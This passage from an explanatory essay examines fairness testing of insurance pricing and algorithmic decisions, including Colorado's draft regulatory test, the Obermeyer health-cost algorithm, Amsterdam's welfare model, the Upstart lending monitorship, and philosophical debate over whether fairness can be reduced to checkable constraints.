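The methods in the last two rows put the same number of people in the right group. One makes random errors, which hide much of the gap by mixing the groups together. The other makes errors based on address, which greatly exaggerate the gap because address also determines premiums.

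Using probabilities gives the right answer here, but only because the insurer charges everyone in the same place the same price. If it charged the best-estimate prices, the true gap would be 320, but the gap estimated from probabilities would still be 192. Everyone in the city has the same estimated chance of belonging to A, so an auditor could not see that members of A pay more than their neighbours in B. In practice, using names as well would reduce these errors, but they would still depend partly on address.

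### The variable test on the two-group example

In step 4, the insurer fits two regressions for the outcome that failed, either approvals or premiums. The first includes all the insurer's external and traditional variables, and the second adds estimated race. The insurer then compares each external variable's coefficient (the amount by which the fitted outcome changes with that variable) between the two regressions. If the coefficient differs, the variable and every model that uses it are "unfairly discriminatory", and the insurer must immediately start correcting the problem.

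Place can serve as the external variable in the example. If the insurer charges the best-estimate prices, the coefficient for living in a city is 320 without group membership and 200 with it. A general formula gives the difference:

coefficient without group − coefficient with group = effect of group × difference in A's share

320 − 200 = 200 × (0.8 − 0.2)

The effect of group is 200, the amount that belonging to A adds to the premium in either place. A's share is 80 percent in the city and 20 percent in the country. The difference is zero only if group has no effect on premiums once place is known, or if A's share is the same in both places. Neither will be exactly true in real data, so almost every external variable will show some difference. The draft sets no minimum difference, so a variable could fail because of one cent.

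The draft would also reject the whole variable, although only 120 of the 320 comes from group membership. A narrower rule could require the insurer to remove that 120 but let it keep charging by place.

A more serious problem is that the draft applies the regressions to premiums instead of losses. The table shows the result for each of the four main price lists if the auditor knows everyone's true group.

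| Price list | A's premium above average | Urban coefficient without group | With group | Verdict on place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 40% | 320 | 200 | unfair |
| Unaware | 24% | 320 | 320 | passes |
| Discrimination-free | 15% | 200 | 200 | passes |
| Flat | 0% | 0 | 0 | not tested |

The insurer with unaware prices passes, although 120 of its surcharge for city living comes from guessing customers' group. Its premiums depend only on place, so adding group to the regression changes nothing. Any insurer that ignored race would also pass, provided the regression contained every variable it used and matched its pricing formula. Only the best-estimate list fails, and it fails for using place, even though the insurer is openly charging by group.

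Real insurers would rarely pass so cleanly. Their formulas are not usually simple sums, so a linear regression would fit their premiums imperfectly, and the estimated race variable would pick up some of the error. The coefficients would then change, and insurers would fail because of the approximation, whether or not they relied on proxies.

Using losses in the regressions would not by itself fix the test. The coefficients would be 320 and 200 whatever prices the insurer charged, so place would fail the test even at an insurer that charged the discrimination-free prices. A useful test would compare the surcharge an insurer charges for place with the 200 that place adds to expected losses within a group. Life insurers would find that figure hard to estimate for new kinds of data, because most customers live for decades after buying a policy.

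For approvals, the draft prescribed logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. A variable's coefficient in such a model can change when race is added, even if the variable is unrelated to race. Suppose half of white applicants and half of Black applicants own their homes. To exaggerate for clarity, suppose the insurer approves 90 percent of white owners, 50 percent of white non-owners, 50 percent of Black owners and 10 percent of Black non-owners. Within each race, owning a home multiplies the odds of approval by 9. If there are equal numbers of white and Black applicants, 70 percent of all owners and 30 percent of all non-owners are approved, so without race in the model, owning a home multiplies the odds by only 5.4. Home ownership is unrelated to race in this example, but it fails the draft's test because its coefficient changes when the insurer adds race.

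The comparison also covers only external variables. A credit score is external, but income that an applicant reports on a form counts as a traditional factor. An insurer might therefore have to stop using the credit score but could keep using income, even if adding race to the model changed both coefficients by the same amount.

### Responses to the draft

The American Academy of Actuaries supported the draft's aim but objected to much of its method. It pointed out that adding variables to a regression often changes the existing coefficients, and offered to help the Division set a threshold. It also warned that p-values shrink as samples grow, so very large insurers might fail the test because of trivial differences. The five-point and 5 percent thresholds largely prevent this in the first comparisons, but step 4 has no such protection.

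The Academy also objected to what the first comparisons hold constant. Insurers could not control for health history, although they commonly use it to decide whom to insure. The draft also treated all permanent life insurance as one type of policy, combining whole life policies, which have guaranteed terms, with universal life policies, which do not and have different premiums. If one group bought more of the expensive kind, an insurer could show a gap in premiums between groups even if it charged everyone the same price for the same policy.

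In comments on a separate Colorado draft, the American Academy of Actuaries asked how anyone would measure a disproportionately negative outcome, and called judging insurers by outcomes for whole classes "a fundamentally different standard". The standard did differ from past ones, but the objection applies to the statute as much as to any rule, because the legislature had already included such outcomes in its definition of unfair discrimination.

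In 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the life insurers' trade association, proposed its own test. It gave companies more choice in how they estimated race. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) supported this, especially if companies used several methods and reported a reasonable range of results. Otherwise, an insurer could choose whichever method showed the smallest gap. The Academy also suggested limiting the search to variables that "materially" contribute to unfair discrimination. This would deal with the one-cent difference but require someone to judge what is material.

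The American Academy of Actuaries doubted that Colorado had enough life insurance applications to give statistically significant results for each product. In a further letter after a September meeting, the Academy (2024) agreed with participants who thought premiums were generally a poor outcome to test, because they depend on many things besides the insurer's models. It still wanted the proposal to address small samples.

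### Governance rules without a test

While the numerical test was under discussion, Colorado adopted rules about how insurers manage their data and models. A rule for life insurers took effect on 14 November 2023, based on the new statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021). Life insurers had to set up a system to check whether their external data and models might discriminate unfairly by race, and to correct any unfair discrimination they detected. The rule did not cover the other traits in the statute, such as sex and disability.

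The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements* extended these duties to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. A company's board or a board committee must oversee the system. Staff must keep an inventory of every external data source and model, monitor how the models perform, and have a procedure for complaints. An officer signs an annual report of no more than ten pages, and a company that cannot confirm its compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem.

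An official can check most of these duties from documents, which would show who was responsible for a price list and which data went into it, but not whether the prices were fair. The insurer in the example could keep a perfect inventory while charging the unaware prices, the discrimination-free prices or the flat price.

The 2025 version also changed when insurers must correct unfair discrimination. The 2023 version required them to correct it "if detected" and to describe whatever testing they had done. The amended rule refers to discrimination detected "through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but the Division had not established any. On a literal reading, the rule's duty to correct discrimination has no effect until the Division adopts a test, though the statute's general ban still applies.

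The Colorado Division of Insurance has repeatedly excused insurers from reporting on tests, first in October 2024. A year later, its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to the life insurance reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and said that later reports would have to describe the testing. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts a testing rule. The Division appears not to have adopted one by early December 2026, more than five years after the statute and three years after the draft.

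### Other states and the national commissioners

New York's financial regulator took a less prescriptive approach in a 2024 circular letter setting out what it expects of insurers. Bailey, in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, describes the regulator's first proposal, which called for governance procedures and for fairness testing of models and variables before insurers used them. Colorado's draft would have examined decisions that insurers had already made. Testing before use can prevent harm, but it requires insurers to predict how a model will affect customers.

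The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Twenty-four states had adopted it by the time regulators were debating whether to write a model law as well (Hilton, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). In 2025 an NAIC working group proposed an evaluation tool to help officials understand how an insurer uses AI. Regulators can choose whether to use the tool when they examine a company's conduct (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*).

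InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* lists 11 states that were due to test the tool, including Colorado and Connecticut, and notes criticism from insurers' trade groups. In September 2026, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association was widening the pilot. An examination can reveal problems that a fixed formula would miss, but two examiners may judge the same model differently.

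Peter Kochenburger, a visiting law professor at Southern University Law Center, said of the NAIC's work since 2020 that "there has yet to be a single, specific right or guideline that consumers have", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*. California is at an earlier stage. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that the state was asking insurers how they use AI and inviting public comment.

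Under a bulletin announced by the Connecticut Insurance Department (2024), insurers are expected to keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI, and those based in the state must complete a certification every year. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that a proposal would add continuing tests and require insurers to have ways of halting unauthorised actions by AI systems.

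On a podcast from the insurance technology company Zinnia, Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Josh Hershman, discussed how the NAIC's model bulletin uses the word "testing" ambiguously and how insurers who are unsure what it means have been reluctant to act. Connecticut's proposal could leave them in the same position unless the state specifies what they must measure and which results count as a failure.

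## Deployed systems that passed one fairness test and failed another

A system can pass the fairness test that officials or companies chose and still fail another that people care about just as much. This has happened with car insurance prices, a programme for very sick patients, a city's welfare checks and an online lender's approvals.

### Credit scores in car insurance

American car insurers commonly charge more to people with poor credit histories, who file claims more often on average. In *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the scores predict claims and found that Black and Hispanic customers were much more likely to have low scores. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10 percent and of Hispanic customers by 4.2 percent. Most of the increase remained when the commission controlled for race, ethnicity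 and income, so only a small part of the scores' effect came from acting as a proxy for those traits. The scores did well on the test of actuarial fairness and fairly well on the test for proxy discrimination, but they widened the difference between groups' average prices.

State lawmakers restricted the scores, often because of a concern about blame that none of these tests covers. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat examined the debates in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), using thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony. According to The Society Pages, insurers argued that the data were fair to use because they predicted claims, while policymakers asked whether customers were to blame for their scores and sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child.

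In a hypothetical example, two drivers have the same low score, one because of overspending and the other because they fell behind on bills after being widowed. Drivers with that score cost the insurer an average of 900 a year, and other drivers cost 600. If widowed drivers with low scores cost only 600, actuarial fairness also supports the exception for them, because the insurer has put two different risks in one class. If they cost 900, the exception is a subsidy for people who had bad luck. Lawmakers who cared about blame could support the exception without knowing what widowed drivers cost.

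Much of the public seems to reason similarly. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use information such as credit scores, web browsing history and changes of address. People drew strong moral distinctions between the types of data, even after being told that the data predicted claims or defaults.

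An official can verify a bereavement exception with a death certificate, but somebody has to decide which misfortunes qualify, and a driver who is poor for ordinary reasons gets no exception. The Society Pages raises a more serious worry, that objections based on blame protect only people whom lawmakers consider "good".

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use software to help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent for the programme.

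The score treated Black and white patients alike as a prediction of cost but not as a guide to illness. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same regardless of race, but at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The software therefore scored them as if they were healthier. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

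The developer chose between the two tests when it decided to predict cost, which is easy to measure and which hospitals want to control. After the researchers contacted the developer, it confirmed their result on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. A federal rule in 2024 required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

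A health insurer setting premiums by actuarial fairness would want exactly the cost prediction this software made. Because the same score would be a sound basis for some decisions but not others, nobody could have certified it as fair without asking how the hospital would use it.

### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, but not gender, nationality or ethnic background, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a 2025 analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the newsroom the model's code and ran tests on the real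 data for it.

The first version produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

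Three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the second suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since a flag was more often a mistake when the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the third row, which it called the false positive share, as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city rejected the second measure because it thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

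The city's definition measures wrongful flags as a share of everyone in a group, including people who do need investigating. The table implies that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of each group, it would meet the city's definition, but it would flag 35 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 26 percent of the Dutch ones. An honest applicant might reasonably care more about that difference than about the city's measure.

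On applications from 2021 and 2022, the first model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then retrained the model with different weights on past applicants. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and facts associated with nationality. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

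Other gaps widened between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in the share of flags that were mistaken, and between full-time parents and people without children, in false positive rates. The impossibility proofs rule out equality on every measure but not improvement on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. For example, raising the cut-off for non-Dutch applicants could have narrowed three of the gaps in the table while widening the fourth.

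The city piloted the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages and cited an analysis of the model's bias. But in the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, with little change in how often they found a problem. The city decided in November to shelve the model.

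Part of the failure is fairly easy to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while the city's staff normally flagged about 7 percent of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was therefore too low, and the city could have fixed this by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The evidence is also limited, because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

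Under Amsterdam's old process, human caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model wrongly flagged the same two groups more often in the pilot, so shelving it returned applicants to a process with similar biases.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans. The model's inputs include applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax lead an independent review.

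Upstart's lending model passed the review's proxy test. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the fourth and final report, no single variable appeared to predict repayment solely or largely because of its correlation with race, national origin, sex or age. The test could not rule out that the software combined variables to form proxies.

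Upstart's model did worse on a test of outcomes, which divided the approval rate of Black applicants by that of white applicants. A ratio below 0.90 counted as a gap large enough to matter. For example, a lender that approved 40 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants would score 0.875. Upstart's ratio was below 0.90. This did not prove illegal discrimination, but it led the monitor to look for a model that would have a smaller gap and still serve Upstart's business.

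Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares the model Upstart was using with two alternatives. Its error measure covers defaults and early repayments, since either can reduce the return on a loan.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | improves | improves to at least 0.90 |
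| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of the banks and investors funding the loans | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so they are an unreliable measure of what another model would cost. Model 2 predicted defaults just as well as the existing model did.

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to tell whether an alternative model was accurate enough. Suppose the existing model's errors on five samples of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so its average on similar samples would usually fall between 493 and 507. The alternative's average of 505 is within that range, so it would be accurate enough under the monitor's method. Upstart compared models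 sample by sample, and would reject the alternative because it did worse on every one.

Using Upstart's real data, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points. Model 2 fell within that range and Model 4 did not, so the monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not already updated its system. Instead, the monitor recommended that Upstart use the same method for future models.

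Upstart's comparison is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference matters. The monitor's method was meant to show that, but does so only indirectly. The standard error shrinks with more samples, so the accuracy a lender must give up depends partly on how it runs its tests. Using 15 samples, as Upstart did, would have cut the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would have passed by 0.2 points, though the monitor thought that range was probably too narrow.

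The monitor had some evidence that small differences in error might not last. In one experiment, a less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to train it, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. But the researchers had used some of the later data to choose the model's variables, so this was not a fully independent test.

Relman Colfax could only make recommendations. Upstart adopted nearly all of them but refused this one, arguing that the banks and investors funding its loans were very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. But it warned that lenders had already optimised their models for accuracy, so they would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to be just as accurate, and testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart proposed a separate programme offering lower rates to disadvantaged groups, but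 the other parties would not endorse it.

The law has since changed in Upstart's favour on the main dispute. In July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules, but it also put new limits on programmes like the one Upstart had proposed (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). BLDS, one of the companies suing over the change, worked on the Upstart review, and the Legal Defense Fund represents the organisations that sued in Massachusetts. Pape (2026) reports in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that Upstart expects its own national bank to replace its partner banks as the main lender on its platform. Investors will still buy the loans, so part of Upstart's argument about outside funders still applies.

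### Eight evaluations of a fairness correction

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the effects of enforcing a fairness criterion on a finished model. The study used existing datasets, not deployed systems. Its eight evaluations covered areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education, and two used the same law school data. Narla trained up to three common types of model for each evaluation. A software tool then set a separate cut-off for each group to bring the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together. The independence criterion requires these rates to be equal, so a gap of 0 satisfies it exactly.

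The table gives five of the 21 results. Random forest and gradient boosting are models that combine many decision trees.

| Prediction and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| Use of health care, logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| Use of health care, random forest | 0.089 | 0.253 |
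| Default on farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 |

The correction reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05. Narla concludes that developers should measure the gap before trying to correct it.

Several of the bad results came from the way Narla measured them. The gap is measured between the highest and lowest groups, however small, and the COMPAS test data included only one Native American and seven Asian defendants. Among groups of at least 30 people, the same correction reduced the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. The random forests had almost memorised their training data, so cut-offs chosen on that data worked badly for new people. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate data, the correction reduced the gap in the health-care case too. With one or the other of these changes, every case that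 had started with a gap above 0.2 improved.

The evidence of harm in nearly fair models is also weaker than it appears. The three gaps grew by only 0.001, 0.011 and 0.022, and all stayed well below 0.1, a level researchers often treat as acceptable. A gap that starts near zero has little room to fall, so chance alone would tend to make it rise.

The correction had a more worrying result on data from the lending company Lending Club. Before it, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterward the ratio was 0.97, almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4 percent, although only 20 percent actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away far more poor borrowers than before. The tool had also changed how it balanced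 the two kinds of error, so the fairness criterion may not be responsible for the whole increase.

The loss of accuracy varied a great deal. In one of the law school evaluations, all three models closed at least 96 percent of the gap, but two lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy while the random forest lost 1. A developer who tried only one model could easily overestimate how much accuracy must be given up for fairness. American lenders also face a legal obstacle, because using different cut-offs by race would generally count as intentional discrimination.

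### Which failures a better specification could cure

The hospital software predicted patients' costs instead of how sick they were, and a better specification could have fixed most of that. An instruction to find the sickest patients would have ruled out cost as the only target, but somebody would still have had to choose a measure of illness. Counting diagnosed conditions misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so it could repeat part of the same mistake. Amsterdam had a milder version of this problem because it trained its model on caseworkers' past judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

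With credit scores, people disagreed about which criterion should count, and Amsterdam faced a similar conflict when it chose among measures of error. A specification can settle such a conflict by stating which criterion takes priority, and people can then challenge that choice before anyone builds the system. But the other criterion still matters, and a driver who thinks prices should depend on blame will still object to a price based on a bereavement, even if it is accurate.

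Upstart and its critics both accepted that accuracy and smaller disparities mattered, but they had not agreed on how much accuracy to give up to reduce disparities. The monitor had to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", without a figure for how much loss was acceptable. If the parties had agreed in 2020 to accept any fairer model that cost funders less than 4 percent of their expected profit, Model 2 would have qualified on the monitor's estimates, but a 3 percent limit would have excluded it. Agreeing on a limit in advance would have prevented the impasse, but the parties might never have agreed on one, and they could not have found the right limit by testing the models.

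Amsterdam's pilot also failed because the model behaved differently with new applicants than it had in testing. Changing the definition of fairness would not have prevented that. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A specification can still require developers to keep measuring results and define which results should stop the system. Narla proposes a monitor that raises an alert when excess disparity builds up over time, but tested it only on simulated changes. Amsterdam measured results for real applicants and stopped after a three-month pilot, but by then it had investigated some of them without good reason.

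## Arguments over whether fairness can be reduced to checkable constraints

Amsterdam's officials could have rewritten their definition of fairness and tried again, but some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think no rewrite would be enough, because checkable constraints cannot capture everything people mean by the word. They point to lasting disagreement about fairness, the difficulty of measuring it, and the way courts weigh the details of each case.

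These arguments may rule out reducing fairness entirely to checkable constraints without ruling out weaker tests. They are a bigger problem for a sufficient test, which certifies prices as fair, than for a necessary test, which only identifies some unfair prices.

### Disagreement about what fairness requires

The argument from disagreement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reasonably hold several different requirements of fairness.
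2. When groups differ in their average losses, no price list meets all of these requirements.
3. Data cannot settle which requirement should give way.
4. Therefore, anyone who writes a checkable constraint takes a side.

The impossibility proofs establish the second premise for some requirements, such as equal distributions of prices combined with equal average losses at each price.

Data settle more than the third premise suggests. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because some people's genes might both incline them to smoke and make them ill. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* points out that this mattered for pricing, because if Fisher was right, charging smokers more meant charging them for their genes. Later research settled that part of the dispute by showing that smoking does cause cancer. But in the example with groups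 A and B, everyone can agree on all four expected losses and still disagree about whether an urban member of A should pay 400, 500 or 600.

The first premise is harder to establish, because one side might be confused. The philosopher Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that disagreement over some concepts is genuine. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils still agree on what "oils" means, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may disagree about how to use the phrase itself. Gallie thought that no argument could settle the second kind of dispute, although both sides could have good arguments.

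Gallie imagined a sport similar to skittles in which the team that plays best is the champion, but there are no points or judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each team's supporters call their own team the champion. Every bowler needs some speed and some sense of direction, so the supporters rank the same qualities in different orders. Gallie gave five conditions for a concept that is disputed in this way, and fairness in insurance seems to meet them.

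| Gallie's condition | In disputes over insurance prices |
|---|---|
| The word praises an achievement | Calling a price fair defends it |
| The achievement has several parts | Matching costs, sharing costs, ignoring race or sex |
| People can rank the parts differently without contradiction | Tarbox put matching costs first; supporters of community rating put sharing first |
| Circumstances can change it in ways nobody can predict | Genetic tests and telematics raised new questions |
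| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and understands something of their reasons | Insurers and civil rights groups answered each other's arguments |

Gallie considered the objection that the supporters are using one word for two different concepts. He replied that they share a concept if every team developed its style by imitating the same model, such as a great team of the past. In *When I say essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) gives a real case from medicine, where proponents of rival accounts of professionalism both claim the physician William Osler as an ancestor. Bowker adds that ranking the goods within such a concept is a moral judgement, so the two sides can disagree without either making a factual mistake.

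People who argue about insurance have no such founding figure. They agree that like cases should be treated alike, but disagree about which customers are alike. Arrow's technical term is a separate concept, so an economist who calls a premium "actuarially unfair" is not contradicting a regulator who calls it fair.

Gallie's account explains why a dispute can last, but it doesn't show that every side is equally right. One of the bowling teams might play best, even if its supporters can never convince the others. Someone who thinks actuarial fairness is the whole of fairness can therefore accept the argument's conclusion and still claim to be on the correct side. Hedden's argument has a similar effect for predictions, since it rules out all but one of the competing criteria as requirements of fairness. The argument from disagreement shows that nobody can defend a full reduction by calculation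 alone, but one could still exist.

Another reply is that different settings call for different requirements. Convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than releasing a guilty one, while a doctor screening for cancer may prefer false alarms to missed cases. A specification could then assign a test to each setting. This helps less in insurance, where the rival conceptions of fairness conflict within the same motor policy.

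A legislature or regulator could also choose the rule by a legitimate procedure, which would give insurers a good reason to comply even if they had opposed the choice. But the procedure settles which rule to enforce, and people can still ask whether that rule is fair. California's motor insurers could price by gender in 2018 but not in 2019. People don't use "fair" to mean only "permitted by a legitimate procedure". If they did, anyone who called the practice unfair in 2018 would have been mistaken until the rule changed.

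Where the sides agree, a checkable constraint can still serve as a necessary condition for fairness. If the insurer tossed a coin for each urban member of A and charged 500 for heads and 700 for tails, the average would still be 600, but no side defends pricing by lottery. A rule that customers with identical records must receive identical quotes would prohibit this, and an auditor could check it by submitting the same record twice. The rule is weak, though, because the best-estimate, unaware, discrimination-free and flat price lists all satisfy it.

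### Measuring what nobody can observe

People who agree on a requirement still have to decide what to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow from the social sciences the idea of a construct, an abstraction that researchers cannot observe and must infer from things they can record. Examples are a teacher's effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful. Researchers assess it by asking, for instance, whether the measurements cover the whole construct, whether they also pick up something else, and what happens when people use them.

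A measurement can be calculated correctly and still be wrong. The software for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Checking the addition would have revealed no mistake. Jacobs and Wallach also mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which suggests the score was measuring something other than effectiveness.

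In the debates on credit scores in motor insurance, public officials argued that low scores predict whether a driver will file a claim after an accident, but not whether the driver will have one. Suppose that drivers with high scores and drivers with low scores each have 10 accidents a year per 100 drivers, and each accident costs 4,000. Drivers with high scores can afford to pay for some repairs themselves and claim for 6 of the 10, while drivers with low scores claim for 9. The insurer's expected losses are then 240 a year for each driver with a high score and 360 for each driver with a low score.

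The two groups' premiums differ by 120, which matches the difference in the insurer's costs, so the prices pass a test of actuarial fairness. Someone who thinks people should pay according to how dangerously they drive will call claims a poor measure, because both groups crash equally often. More claims data would make the figures of 240 and 360 more precise but would not help decide which standard of fairness is right.

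Jacobs and Wallach think that many disputes about fairness metrics are debates about values, including the one between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. They object that conducting that debate in mathematics hides the choice between values from the people the system will affect most. They think developers can still measure fairness but should state which understanding of it they are measuring.

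A test can be good even if designing it requires judgement. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height requires decisions about whether to include shoes and hair, and that sitting height may matter more for someone who uses a wheelchair. Yet an attendant can reliably enforce a rule that children must be 120 centimetres tall to go on a ride. Fairness is harder to measure because people also disagree about what they want to measure.

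How hard fairness is to check depends on how it is defined. Equal premiums look much easier to check than expected losses or proxy effects, because an auditor can read them from a price list, but people who pay equal premiums can still receive unequal benefits. When Prudential cut benefits for Black adults in 1881, an auditor who compared only adults' premiums would have found nothing wrong.

Poor measurement weakens necessary tests as well as sufficient ones. Suppose a regulator treats any gap above 200 between the average premiums of A and B as unfair. At the unaware prices, an auditor who guessed people's groups from their addresses could find a gap of 320 instead of the true 192 and fail the insurer. Better data on group membership could correct this mistake, but would not show whether 200 was the right limit.

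### Courts and context

European courts rarely use a fixed test for discrimination. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) examined the case law of the European Court of Justice and national courts. They found that judges decide case by case which group has suffered a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large the disadvantage must be and what evidence to accept.

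The threshold is usually a phrase such as "considerably more" women than men. When the court has relied on figures, it has inferred discrimination where women made up 80, 87 or 89 percent of the people a rule affected. An adviser to the court thought 60 percent would probably be too low, but judges may accept a smaller disparity if it has lasted for years. They have rejected accurate statistics that covered the wrong population, such as figures on part-time workers in Berlin when the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. In one case the court needed no statistics, because the rule favoured job applicants who had done military service and only men had to serve.

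American courts have sometimes objected to racial preferences because they were expressed as fixed numbers. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 150, but upheld the law school's practice of considering race flexibly alongside other factors. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that many corrections for algorithmic bias resemble the points system. They found courts more willing to accept numerical preferences in government contracts, where a public body was making up for its own past discrimination, so the same calculation could be lawful in one context and unlawful in another. In 2023 the Supreme Court also ruled against flexible race-conscious admissions, so universities can no longer avoid the legal problem by considering race without assigning it a number.

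Wachter and colleagues conclude that fairness "cannot and arguably should not be automated", because software cannot make the judgements about local circumstances that courts make. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for European law, which legislators deliberately wrote in general terms, but less well for fairness itself, because judges could be using their discretion badly.

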